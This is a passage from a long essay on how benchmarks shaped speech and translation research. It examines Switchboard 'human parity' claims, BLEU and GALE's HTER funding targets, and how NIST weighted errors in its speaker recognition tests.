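IBM's vendor, Appen, knew about the experiment, chose transcribers who had done well on earlier projects, and taught them the conventions behind the reference transcripts. Three of them worked independently, taking 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech, and a senior colleague checked their work. After this check, their error rates were 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6% on Switchboard, and 6.8%, 7.6% and 7.8% on CallHome. IBM quoted the error rates of the best transcriber, chosen by score on the test itself. The averages, 5.3% and 7.4%, are a fairer estimate of what one careful transcriber can do.

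IBM's extra care in transcribing made little difference on Switchboard but a large one on CallHome, perhaps because its transcribers could hear the whole conversation and get used to the speakers. Microsoft's transcribers left out the word "I" 73 times on CallHome, while IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times. A transcriber working at commercial speed may well miss a faint "I" that someone listening for the third time would catch.

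Human error on this task therefore depends on how much effort the transcribers make. On a similar test set from 2003, the Linguistic Data Consortium found that very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. Microsoft's claim was reasonable as a comparison with the service it was buying, and that comparison would be useful to a company deciding whether to keep paying for ordinary transcripts. But "human parity" suggests that the machine hears as well as a person, and on CallHome IBM's system made about 50% more errors than IBM's best transcriber.

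Microsoft's August system equalled IBM's best human score on Switchboard. The report gave no CallHome result and left that test to future work.

### Shared speakers and a small test

The two parts of the test also differed in their speakers. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part appear in the training data, some of them in as many as eight other conversations. They thought this overlap made the machines' scores deceptively good, because neural networks are very good at memorising speech patterns from their training data. Stolcke and Droppo suspect that NIST overlooked the problem when it chose the recordings. DARPA's researchers had caught the same problem in 1988, before it affected a test.

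Stolcke and Droppo checked this on Microsoft's system. Its average error rate was 5.9% for the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these people, had almost the same gap, 6.0% against 7.7%, so the four new speakers were apparently just harder to understand.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but a sample of four speakers is too small to rule out a moderate one. Error rates varied between speakers with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, so the average for four speakers has a standard error of 2.7 ÷ √4, or about 1.35 points. Sharing speakers could have lowered the Switchboard score by half a point, more than the gap between IBM's machine and its best transcriber, without showing up in this comparison.

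The Switchboard part of the test is 2.1 hours long and contains about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's lead of 0.1 points over its transcribers amounts to about 21 words. NIST's usual statistical tests found no significant difference. A different set of 40 speakers who varied as much as these could also easily have moved the score by most of a point in either direction.

The test, from 2000, was also old. By 2017 people were making calls over different equipment and talking about different things. Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues complain in *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020) that most available corpora of spontaneous conversation were by then more than 20 years old.

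### Disagreements and mistakes

Even if a score of 5.1% for both humans and machines were perfectly fair, they could be making different kinds of error, because an error rate counts differences of opinion and mistakes alike. Church and Hestness (2019) draw this distinction in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, starting with programs that label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Human judges agree with each other about as often as the programs agree with the judges. But when two judges disagree, both may have a good reason, whereas computers "make mistakes that no person would ever make".

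Microsoft's lists of common errors contain examples of each. On CallHome, its transcribers disagreed with the reference seven times about how to spell what is apparently someone's name, writing "bensi" instead of "bentsy". The recogniser's most common error was writing "uh-huh" for "uh", which it did 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, compared with four and five times for the transcribers. The two sounds have nearly opposite uses. People say "uh" to show that they have more to say, and "uh-huh" to encourage the other person to go on. Confusing them could matter a good deal in a transcript of a negotiation, where someone hesitating over an offer might appear to go along with it.

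Most of the other errors made by humans and machines were similar. Both made mistakes on short words such as "and", "it" and "was", and both tended to make more errors on the same speakers. At a speech conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, one by a person and one by the machine, next to the correct text. Visitors picked out the human transcript in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

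This weakens Church and Hestness's objection for Switchboard but does not remove it. The visitors saw one utterance at a time and could not hear the recording. They were judging whether an error looked human, and a harmful error can look human too, as when a transcript drops "not" and reverses the speaker's meaning but still reads smoothly.

Church and Hestness suggest having people judge each case in which the machine and the reference disagree. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) later did something similar for Switchboard in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, correcting the reference transcripts and changing the scoring rules. The record error rate for a research system fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, so almost half of its apparent errors came from the references or the rules. The human error rates reported in 2017 would presumably have fallen as well. When the measurement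 is off by about two percentage points, a difference of a few tenths of a point between a person and a machine is very weak evidence of which is better.

### Recognisers outside the benchmark

Godfrey noticed that systems did much better on standard research tests than on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about. Church and Hestness call this Godfrey's gap. They blame the assumption that test and training data come from the same population, which they compare to students asking what will be on the exam. Developers have to train on the data available today, but users will bring new topics, new words and recordings that nobody could have collected in advance. Speech researchers had a rule of thumb that error rates in actual use were two to four times those in an evaluation.

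Lippmann's 1997 survey had already set the best machine result on each corpus against human listeners.

| Material | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings with any error) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Spoken letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Naval database queries, with a grammar | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news with loud car noise | 12.8% | About 1% |
| Switchboard conversations | 43% | 4% |

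Some of the human figures are rough. The one for naval queries comes from a single listener who missed three words, and the one for letters comes from a harder task than the machine's. But people made fewer errors on every task, usually by a factor of ten or more. They also coped much better when conditions changed. Car noise hardly affected the listeners, while recognisers without software to adapt to it had error rates above 40%. By 2017 machines had closed the gap in the last row, at least for strangers on the telephone, but this does not show that they had also become as adaptable as people.

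Szymański and colleagues, most of whom worked for the telephone-systems company Avaya, tested three leading commercial recognisers in 2020 on 50 call-centre conversations. The conversations contained 2.2 hours of speech and came from travel bookings, finance, telecommunications and two kinds of insurance. Two professional annotators wrote the reference transcripts. The researchers also tested the recognisers on the 2000 NIST recordings.

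| Recogniser | Switchboard | CallHome | Call centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |

The commercial products made roughly twice as many errors as the best published systems of the time, which had error rates of about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome, on the same recordings. Szymański and colleagues give two reasons. Research laboratories usually worked from recordings already cut into stretches of speech, while the products had to find the speech in five-minute pieces of audio. The laboratories had also fitted their models of word sequences to this kind of conversation, while a commercial product has to serve many kinds of customers.

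The third recogniser's error rate on the Switchboard calls was about five points above the published record, and its error rate in the call centres was another six points higher. Nearly half of the gap between the published record and the call centres therefore had nothing to do with the callers. Each product's CallHome score was within a point of its call-centre score, so the CallHome results available in 2017 were a much better guide to real calls than the Switchboard results.

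Legal reasons prevented the study from naming the products or releasing the recordings, so nobody else can check the result. Call centres are also only one use of speech recognition, and error rates varied a lot even there, from 13.7% for the best product on one kind of insurance call to 23.3% for the worst on telecommunications calls. The harder calls contained more dates, prices, places and product names, which a company would particularly want to be right.

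Error rates also depend on who is speaking. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it came from how the recognisers processed sound rather than from differences in vocabulary or grammar. An average over a test with few Black speakers would almost completely hide this gap.

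Recognisers have improved since then, especially on difficult speech. Szymański and colleagues cite error rates of 46 to 73% for dinner-party conversations in 2019, while Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives about 25% for systems from 2023 and 2024. The textbook's error rate for speakers of African American English is less than half of Koenecke's for Black speakers, though the selection of recordings may differ. Its error rate for telephone conversations between strangers is about the same as the 2017 Switchboard scores.

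Error rates can still vary widely with subject and setting, even for one recogniser in one language. *SpokesBiz* (2023) reports that Whisper large-v2, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, had an error rate of 15.2% on student presentations in Polish, where one person spoke at a steady pace, and 26% on lively Polish podcasts about video games.

### Three meanings of overfitting

People who distrust benchmark scores often say that systems have overfitted to the test. They may mean that developers tuned their systems to a test they had used too often, that test material got into the training data, or that the test covered only a small part of what users do. These problems have different remedies, and the Switchboard record contains more evidence for some than for others.

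Tuning to a reused test could explain the higher error in use, since laboratories had been scoring themselves on the same 2.1 hours of speech for 17 years. If they had mainly been learning that test's quirks, their improvements should have shrunk or vanished on other recordings. Saon and colleagues worried about this, so they also tested IBM's system on sets from 2002 to 2004 that had been unused for more than a decade. The table compares their starting network with their final system.

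| Recordings | Starting WER | Final WER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, Switchboard | 8.0% | 5.5% | 31% |
| 2000, CallHome | 14.3% | 10.3% | 28% |
| 2002 | 12.2% | 8.3% | 32% |
| 2003 | 11.6% | 8.3% | 28% |
| 2004, test set | 11.0% | 8.0% | 27% |
| 2004, development set | 10.8% | 8.0% | 26% |

The improvements carried over almost completely. Microsoft's August 2017 system provides a second piece of evidence. Xiong and colleagues tuned it on recordings from 2002 and got an error rate of 7.2% on them, but 5.1% on the 2000 test. Tuning normally lowers the error rate on the tuning data, so the 2002 recordings must have been harder than the 2000 test by enough to outweigh that effect.

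Reusing the test set probably did so little harm because the systems really were improving so much. Picking the luckiest of several equally good systems might gain a few tenths of a point on 21,400 words, whereas better networks and more data took ten points off the error rate. Reuse becomes more dangerous as scores level off, because a few tenths can then decide who holds the record. IBM's comparison covers only the company's latest round of improvements. All six test sets contain American telephone conversations, so the comparison cannot show whether the same gains would have appeared in a call centre.

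The training data included speech from 36 of the test speakers but none of the test conversations, so the overlap was milder than the contamination that now affects tests of language models. Its effect on the score is still uncertain. A laboratory could measure it by replacing those speakers' training data with the same amount of speech from other people and training the recogniser again.

The evidence is strongest for the third fault, a test narrower than actual use. The same systems did much worse when callers knew each other, and commercial products did even worse with customers calling to change a booking. Some laboratories noticed this early. In *Evolution of the Performance of Automatic Speech Recognition Algorithms*, a 2001 paper by IBM researchers, Zweig describes trying recognisers on both Switchboard and voicemail and finding them "brittle" when the type of speech changed.

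Testers can check for tuning by recording new conversations in the same way as the old ones, and for overlap by making sure that the speakers are new. Neither check would have revealed the error rates that Szymański and Koenecke found, because new Switchboard calls would still have been strangers chatting about a set topic. To measure those error rates, testers have to find out who will use the recogniser and record them using it, which costs more and often raises privacy law problems. They also have to repeat this when the users change.

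## Machine translation, 2001–2011: funding tied to a score

Two careful people transcribing the same telephone call will write down nearly the same words, but two people translating the same news story will word it differently, and both translations may be good. For one report about a man called Orejuela, one translator wrote that he "was led to the American plane" and another described him as "being escorted to the plane". The second translation is competent, but it would get a poor word error rate if a tester used the first as the reference.

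In 2001 IBM researchers introduced an automatic score, BLEU, which compares a system's output with several human translations. NIST adopted it for its translation tests. DARPA's next translation programme, GALE, used human editors instead of BLEU to score systems. Contractors who missed GALE's yearly targets could lose their funding.

### How BLEU works

BLEU measures how many short sequences of words in the output also occur in a reference translation. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) works through an example with four human translations of a sentence about a man named Orejuela. The machine's version was: "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." It has 18 words, because punctuation marks count as words.

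| Length of sequence | Number in the output | Number found in a reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 words | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 words | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

The words "when" and "taken" do not count as matches because none of the four translators used them. The third unmatched word is a comma. The output has two commas, but no reference has more than one, and the program counts a word at most as many times as it appears in any one reference. Without this limit, a system could raise its score by repeating common words.

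The program combines the four shares by their geometric mean, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root:

(0.83 × 0.59 × 0.31 × 0.20)^¼ = 0.42

An ordinary average would give 0.48. The geometric mean drops further when one share is low, and it is zero if any share is zero, so a system gains little by producing the right words in a scrambled order.

A system could still try to print only the words it was sure of. The fragment "to the American plane" would match perfectly at every length. BLEU therefore includes a penalty for short output. If the output has *c* words and the reference closest to it in length has *r*, and *c* is less than *r*, the program multiplies the score by

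brevity penalty = e^(1 − *r*/*c*)

The closest reference also has 18 words, so there is no penalty and the score stays at 0.42. The four-word fragment would score e^(1 − 18/4), or 0.03. In a real test, the program adds up the matches and lengths for all sentences, then calculates one score.

BLEU checks word order only within these short sequences. Callison-Burch and colleagues cut the Orejuela sentence into eight pieces, splitting it wherever a pair of neighbouring words did not match a reference. All 40,320 orderings of the pieces keep every match, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". Replacing "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower the score either. No working system would produce such sentences, so the example proves that BLEU is crude but not how far it misleads, which depends on the errors real systems make.

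### NIST's open tests

NIST began its translation tests in 2001, and from 2002 LDC supplied the texts and reference translations. Twenty teams from seven countries entered the 2005 round, according to NIST (2005). They translated 100 news articles from Arabic, 100 from Chinese, or both. The articles dated from 1 December 2004 or later, and teams could train only on older material, which kept the test articles out of the training data. As in the speech tests, each team ran its own system and sent NIST the output.

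People also judged some of the translations. Two English speakers each gave every sentence one score from 1 to 5 for fluency and another for adequacy, or how much of the reference translation's meaning it conveyed. Repeating this after every code change was impractical. BLEU needed no further human work once the references existed, and NIST gave away the scoring program, so developers could see the effect of a change the same day.

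Researchers soon automated the tuning of translation systems as well. A statistical system combines several kinds of evidence, such as how often one phrase is translated as another and how natural the English sounds. In a method called minimum error rate training, a program searched for the weights on this evidence that gave the highest BLEU score on development data. Callison-Burch and colleagues complained that conference papers routinely claimed better translations because BLEU had risen, without printing a single example.

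### The 2005 disagreement

The table gives the main BLEU scores for Arabic in 2005. Google came first by a wide margin.

| Entry | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Google | 0.513 |
| University of Southern California | 0.466 |
| IBM | 0.465 |
| University of Maryland | 0.450 |
| Johns Hopkins and Cambridge | 0.435 |
| Linear B | 0.430 |
| University of Edinburgh | 0.397 |
| Systran | 0.108 |

Human judges put Linear B first. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared BLEU scores with human scores for the seven entries that people had judged, using R², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other explains. R² was 0.14 for adequacy and 0.002 for fluency, so BLEU was almost useless for predicting the judges' scores. Without Linear B, R² rose to 0.87 for adequacy and 0.74 for fluency.

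Linear B's entry was unusual because people had helped produce it. The helpers knew no Arabic, but they chose among the system's alternative phrases, tidied the English and looked up the spelling of names with a search engine. NIST listed the entry separately because they had access to information from after the cut-off date. Callison-Burch had also written Linear B's description of its system, so he had some stake in how people saw the result.

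The case therefore shows that a human editor can greatly improve a translation without a matching rise in BLEU, not that BLEU ranked automatic systems wrongly. In one reference translation, an Iranian called Kharazi would boycott a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. Linear B's version used "will not attend" and "interfering", and the judges gave it fours and fives. A rival's version had about as many matching sequences but never made clear that Kharazi was staying away, and the judges gave it twos and threes.

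The other six entries were all statistical systems of one type, trained on the same collection of translated texts, and most had weights tuned to BLEU. The close agreement between BLEU and the judges applies to systems as similar as these, and the R² of 0.87 is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only six of them.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared three fully automatic systems for translating French into English. One was Systran's commercial translator, which used rules written by people. The other two were statistical systems, one trained on about 14 to 15 million words in each language and the other on a sixty-fourth of that. They chose the one with less training data because its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and scored Systran much higher than its BLEU score would suggest. The statistical systems were trained on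 text from the same collection as the test sentences, so they had probably picked up its usual wording, which BLEU rewards.

If Systran's Arabic system also used rules, its score of 0.108 in NIST's Arabic test may therefore have understated its quality. A sponsor who saw only that table would have had good reason to put all the money into statistical systems. Those systems may well have deserved the money, but the table was weak evidence of how much better they were.

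BLEU could also discourage changes to a statistical system. Researchers had tried adding grammar, or a component for choosing between the senses of a word, and had judged these additions unsuccessful when BLEU scores did not rise. Callison-Burch and colleagues thought human judges should re-evaluate some of this work. They still recommended BLEU for tracking one system's progress, comparing similar systems and setting weights.

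### GALE's yearly targets

DARPA also had doubts about BLEU. Joseph Olive managed its GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation) programme. In his slides *Language Research at DARPA* (Olive, 2006), he called BLEU a great research tool for scores between 0.20 and 0.50, but thought it favoured statistical systems and was insensitive to accuracy. He showed a sentence from a system that had scored 0.51 in 2005 and one from a system that had scored 0.34, and asked which was which. One sentence was awkward but complete, and the other was missing its main verb.

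DARPA began GALE in 2005 under its director Anthony Tether, who was known for demanding yearly metrics. The programme aimed to build software that could translate Arabic and Chinese broadcasts, news and web pages into English. BBN, IBM and SRI each led a team. *High-tech federal agency trying to build a better translator* (Bergstein, 2006) reports that DARPA could drop the worst team after any year, or end the whole programme. The contractors called these yearly decisions "go/no-go".

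The score was the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. An editor changes the machine's output as little as possible until it is understandable English with the same meaning as a reference translation. Then

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the reference

A shift moves a group of words to another place and counts as one edit, no matter how long the group is or how far it moves. DARPA's accuracy figure was 100% minus HTER.

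*Edit Distance* (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, 2006) gives an example in which a system wrote, about a military conflict, "on October 6 on a a comprehensive blockade against Palestine". The editor inserted a comma and "the Israeli military" (four insertions), replaced "on" with "began", deleted the extra "a" and moved "on October 6" to the end. That is seven edits against a 20-word reference, for an HTER of 35% and an accuracy of 65%. GALE's first-year target for translating speech was also 65%, so a system could reach it with sentences about this garbled.

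HTER does not penalize a good paraphrase. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that wrote "this week the Saudis denied" where the reference had "Saudi Arabia denied this week", and that left out the word "American" later in the sentence. A program comparing the two directly counts four edits in 13 words, or 31%. HTER counts only the edits a human editor would need to make, in this case adding "American", which gives about 8%.

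Before the first official test, NIST tried the method on Chinese news and compared it with slow, careful judgements of meaning. The average correlation with those judgements was 0.83 for the edit rate and 0.76 for BLEU. Przybocki and colleagues note that this difference is 2.45 times the standard error of the edit-rate figure. But the BLEU figure is just as uncertain, and if the two errors are independent, the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. Human editing was probably the better measure, but by less than one might hope given the extra work.

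| | DARPA's estimate before GALE | First-year target | BBN's first-year result | Five-year target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic text | 55% | 75% | 75.3% | 95% |
| Chinese text | 55% | 75% | 75.2% | 95% |
| Arabic speech | 35% | 65% | 69.4% | 95% |
| Mandarin speech | 35% | 65% | 67.1% | 95% |

IBM did better than BBN on Arabic text, and SRI did better in Mandarin. DARPA kept all three teams. Its targets were pass marks, like the 1971 target for semantic error, but DARPA raised them every year, so a team that passed had to keep improving.

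BBN passed on Chinese text by 0.2 percentage points, or about 40 edits in 20,000 words. The choice of editors could make a far larger difference. In *Rosetta* (2006), Salim Roukos, one of BLEU's inventors and the leader of IBM's team, reports an experiment on 18 Arabic news documents. The three teams' translations were 79 to 81% accurate when the Linguistic Data Consortium's editors corrected them, and 66 or 67% accurate when IBM's own editors did. With a threshold of 75%, every team would have passed with the first group of editors and failed with the second.

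The consortium had trained its editors to make as few changes as possible, which probably explains much of the gap. Snover and colleagues found that editors without that instruction produced much higher error rates. The official procedure also used two editing teams and kept whichever version of each segment needed fewer changes. IBM's error rate on Arabic news fell from 21.2% after the first edit to 16.5% in the final result. The three teams finished in the same order with both groups of editors, although two of the teams were almost level when IBM's editors did the editing. HTER was therefore better for comparing teams than for deciding whether one of them had reached 75%.

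### Bigger teams and borderline documents

A go/no-go target applied to a team's final output, regardless of who had built each part, so teams had reason to recruit strong partners. BBN's third-year report, *AGILE* (Makhoul, 2010), describes work by eleven organisations, including Cambridge University and LIMSI, which had competed against BBN in the 1993 speech tests. IBM's team had seven members in 2006.

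The partners combined their recognisers. BBN ran four Arabic recognisers and combined their transcripts, which gave fewer errors than combining three. For Mandarin, Cambridge's recogniser adapted to the output of BBN's and LIMSI's before producing the final transcript. BBN also tried giving omitted words extra weight when it combined transcripts, because it wanted a better translation rather than the lowest word error rate. Laboratories had combined recognisers long before GALE, but a team that needed one more point to keep its contract had an extra reason to do so.

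Combination also made it harder to tell how much a new method helped. Cambridge found that neural-network inputs cut errors substantially in a simple recogniser but much less in a full system with several other improvements. The gain in the full system was still large enough to make the inputs worth keeping, but a method with a smaller effect might have shown no gain there.

After the first year, DARPA no longer let teams offset badly translated documents with good ones. Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* gives the third-year targets for speech as 80% accuracy on 80% of the Mandarin material and 85% accuracy on 85% of the Arabic. Suppose a Mandarin test has ten equally long documents, and a team translates seven with 95% accuracy and three with 50%. Its average of 81.5% would meet a simple 80% target, but the team fails because only 70% of the material reaches 80% accuracy.

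The new rule protected users from translations that were good on average but useless for particular stories. It also changed which documents were worth a team's time. Raising one document from 79% to 80% could decide the result, while raising another from 50% to 75% would have no effect, and a team could ignore the hardest fifth of the Mandarin material. Although teams did not choose the test documents, they could decide which kinds of error to work on. BBN reviewed the documents that had missed the targets, listed the most common causes and planned the next year's work around them.

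IBM tried to predict which documents would pass by estimating HTER from BLEU scores, but for news documents the estimates had a standard error of five or six points, far too much for documents near the passing threshold. Roukos calculated that his team would need 100 documents around the threshold to be 95% confident of passing, which meant about 1,000 development documents for each type of material. IBM's recogniser had done badly on a Lebanese channel that was almost absent from its training data, so Roukos also wanted at least ten hours of speech from every source.

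In the third year, BBN's team met all four of its Arabic targets, for news text, web text, news broadcasts and broadcast conversations. In Chinese it met only the target for web text, though it came close on the others and had the best results of any team. Human translators had also been less accurate in Chinese than in Arabic, so a target that assumed similar progress in both languages was partly a guess about how hard each one was. BBN was already planning its fourth year when it reported these results, so missing a target did not automatically end a team's work.

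### The price of human editing

*Management of Large Annotation Projects Involving Multiple Human Judges* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2008) describes the editing for GALE's second year. The 36 editors had 390,000 words to correct, and four people worked on each version. At about three hours each for every 1,200 words, the work comes to 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. The editors also re-corrected 12,000 words from the first year to help DARPA compare the two years' results.

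The results came slowly too. In 2006 the teams received the test in June and heard DARPA's decision three months after handing in their translations, by which time they had already started the second year. Teams couldn't use such a score to guide small daily improvements. In GALE's third year, BBN still judged some changes by a combination of BLEU and an automatically calculated edit rate.

The best argument for BLEU is that teams that developed their systems largely with automatic scores also reached DARPA's targets based on human editing, so they cannot just have been learning to exploit the formula. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the starting figure of 55% was DARPA's estimate for news stories, while the GALE tests included harder material. But the translations were useful. Robinson reports in *Soldiers Search Syntax* that US Central Command received about 5,000 Arabic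 articles a week and that analysts used GALE's software to pick out some 300 for human translation.

GALE sensibly used a cheap automatic score for development and a more expensive score, based on human editing, for the funding decision. This would have worked less well if one team had built a very different kind of system, because its developers would have had no reliable score for their daily work. DARPA could have made the pass mark more trustworthy by having a second group of editors correct part of each test and treating a result as undecided when the two groups disagreed about whether a team had passed.

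Researchers still report BLEU because it takes little computation and lets them compare new results with old ones. Specialists in evaluation now generally prefer neural networks that are trained to predict human ratings and can give credit for a paraphrase. The human ratings also contain errors. Slator (2025), a translation-industry publication, describes experiments in which Google had people mark the errors in translations and then review the markings. They found errors they had missed the first time, and changed even more markings when they reviewed someone else's work.

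## Speaker recognition and surprise languages: tests renewed each round

GALE's teams knew from the start that every test would be in Arabic or Chinese, so they could spend years on the peculiarities of those two languages. NIST's speaker recognition tests, which began in 1996, were less predictable because NIST kept changing the telephones, the languages and the scoring formula. In 2012 IARPA, the research funder for the US intelligence agencies, started Babel, a programme whose tests were even less predictable. In each period, teams had a limited time to build a system for a new language, and they found out which language only when that time began.

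### Misses and false alarms

A speaker recogniser decides whether a particular person is talking in a recording, regardless of what is said. In each trial, it gets a sample of that person's voice and the recording to check.

Speaker recognisers of the 1990s decided whether a recording matched a target speaker by comparing two statistical models, one of the target's voice and one of many people's voices together. If the test recording was 200 times as probable under the first model as under the second, the likelihood ratio was 200. The recogniser accepted the match if this ratio was above a threshold. Later systems represent voices differently but still produce a score and need a threshold.

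A recogniser that rejects the right person has made a miss, and one that accepts the wrong person has made a false alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. To rank systems, NIST therefore has to decide how bad each error is, as the ATIS testers did when they counted a wrong answer double. NIST's formula also takes account of how often the person is really there:

detection cost = cost of a miss × miss rate × share of true matches + cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate × share of non-matches

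Suppose a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Detection cost if 1% of trials are true matches | 0.010 + 0.020 = 0.030 | 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.025 |
| Detection cost if 5% of trials are true matches | 0.050 + 0.019 = 0.069 | 0.100 + 0.005 = 0.105 |

System B does better if 1% of trials are true matches, and system A does better if 5% are. The ranking switches at about 1.5%. A and B could even be the same recogniser with two different thresholds.

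The share of true matches in the formula is an assumption about how people will use the system. Przybocki, Martin and Le point out in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles* that it need not equal the share in the test data. About one trial in eleven was a true match in the main 2004 test, but NIST scored it as if the figure were one in a hundred.

Whoever sets the weights is therefore partly choosing the winner, and has to know what the system is for. Gonzalez-Rodriguez's *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* contrasts several uses. A low-risk telephone service that attracts few impostors mainly needs to avoid turning away its own customers. At a high-security site, letting in a stranger is far worse than turning away someone who belongs there. When someone searches a huge archive for one voice, there are very few true matches to find, so even a low false alarm rate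 can leave them far outnumbered by false ones. A tester should settle the weights before seeing any results, and should publish the miss and false alarm rates so that people with other uses can apply their own weights. Since 1996, NIST has drawn curves showing the two error rates at every threshold.

Researchers often quote the equal error rate instead, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. It needs no weights, but it measures performance at a threshold few users would choose. In *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT* (Brno University of Technology), Matějka, Plchot and colleagues (2020) note that practical systems usually need either very few false alarms or very few misses.

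### How NIST changed the weights

NIST divides a system's detection cost by that of a system that ignores the recordings and always gives the same answer, whichever answer gives the lower detection cost. A system that scores 1 is therefore no better than one that always says "no". The last two columns of the table show what systems A and B would have scored under the weights of different rounds if their thresholds had stayed the same.

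| Rounds | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Assumed share of true matches | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2008 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2010 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1% and 0.5%, averaged | 3.1 | 0.9 |

In 2010 NIST made false alarms count about 100 times as much, relative to misses, as they had before. Under the new weighting, two respectable systems would have scored far worse than a system that rejected everybody. Developers had to raise their thresholds a great deal, which made false alarms rare, so NIST needed many more trials to measure them. The main test grew from almost 100,000 trials in 2008 to 750,000 in 2010. In 2012 NIST partly reversed the change by averaging the 2010 score with one that assumed true matches were more common.

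A recogniser could separate voices very well and still do badly because its developers had picked the wrong threshold. They had to choose it before they saw the answers, and Gonzalez-Rodriguez thought this choice was perhaps the most critical part of an entry. To measure how much a poor threshold had hurt a system, NIST also calculated the best score the system could have achieved with a perfect one.

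From 2006, NIST invited teams to submit likelihood ratios that would be valid for any use. The evaluation plan for the latest round, NIST (2024), required them, and NIST applied the thresholds itself. If 1% of trials are true matches and the two types of error are weighted equally, the odds are 99 to 1 against a match before anyone examines the recording, so the right threshold is a likelihood ratio of 99. If 0.5% are true matches, the threshold is 199. A team whose ratios are accurate does well at both thresholds without knowing the intended uses in advance.

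### New phones, microphones and languages

Using a different phone changes how a person's voice is recorded, and a recogniser can mistake this for a change of speaker. Gonzalez-Rodriguez reports equal error rates that show how much such changes affect accuracy.

| Change in the test | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds of test speech instead of 30 | 6% | 15% |
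| Other microphones instead of a telephone | 2% | 4–8%, depending on the microphone |
| Speaker uses a different language from the voice sample | 3% | 8% |

Early rounds used Switchboard-style conversations, mostly in English and at first over landlines. The best results on landline calls changed little between 1998 and 2001. When NIST switched to mobile phones in 2002, the best results got worse on recordings with two speakers.

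In 2004 NIST began using a new collection called Mixer. Of its 310 target speakers, 225 were fluent in English and another language, and the true matches always paired calls from different phone numbers. When systems had eight conversations from which to learn each voice, the best one did worse than the best systems of the previous two years. But in 2005, on calls from the same collection, the best equal error rate on the basic task fell by about half. When systems were set to miss 10% of true matches, the best one had about a fifteenth as many false alarms as the best one a year earlier.

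New kinds of data also gave researchers reasons to try new methods. In 2001 George Doddington showed that the pairs and triples of words people habitually use help identify them, and NIST added a test with up to 16 conversations per speaker, enough to learn such habits. At a workshop the next year, researchers built recognisers that used intonation, pronunciation, word choice and the way people take turns. Word choice alone gave an equal error rate of 11%. All these methods combined reached 0.7%, the same as a standard recogniser that analysed only the sound of the voice. Adding that recogniser to the combination lowered the rate to 0.2%.

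Most teams later dropped the extra methods, which needed a lot of computation and helped less when there was little speech to learn from. They concentrated on estimating how a phone or microphone had altered the sound and removing that effect. NIST had also encouraged this by including calls that LDC had recorded on eight microphones at once.

The 2010 round went back to English only. The best published equal error rates on its telephone calls eventually fell below 1%. Matějka and colleagues attribute this partly to over-tuning of the systems' settings and the choice of training data. In 2016 NIST used calls from outside the United States for the first time. Callers spoke Cantonese or Tagalog, and the Cantonese test recordings had about 35 seconds of speech, compared with 141 seconds in 2010.

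In earlier experiments, the Brno team had good results with inputs from a neural network trained to tell speech sounds apart. In 2016 these inputs did badly, which the team calls a bitter surprise, most likely because they depended on the languages in the training data. More tests in English would probably not have revealed this weakness, no matter how many new speakers NIST recruited.

In 2018, NIST added telephone calls in Tunisian Arabic and sound from amateur videos. The 2021 round used recordings of more than 200 people who spoke Cantonese and also Mandarin, English or both. For the latest round, in 2024, people who spoke Tunisian Arabic, French and English made telephone calls, recorded videos and supplied selfies. Systems had to recognise a person from voice, face or both. Test recordings contained as little as five seconds of speech, and some had several speakers.

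Eleven teams from 26 organisations took part in 2024. Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* that combining voice and face worked significantly better than using either alone. Each team had to enter a system trained only on a standard collection, and could enter another trained on any data it chose. The extra data helped a good deal. Some systems did better with three 10-second voice samples than with three 60-second ones, even though the longer samples contained the shorter ones. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) later examined the effects of sample length, language and multiple speakers in more detail.

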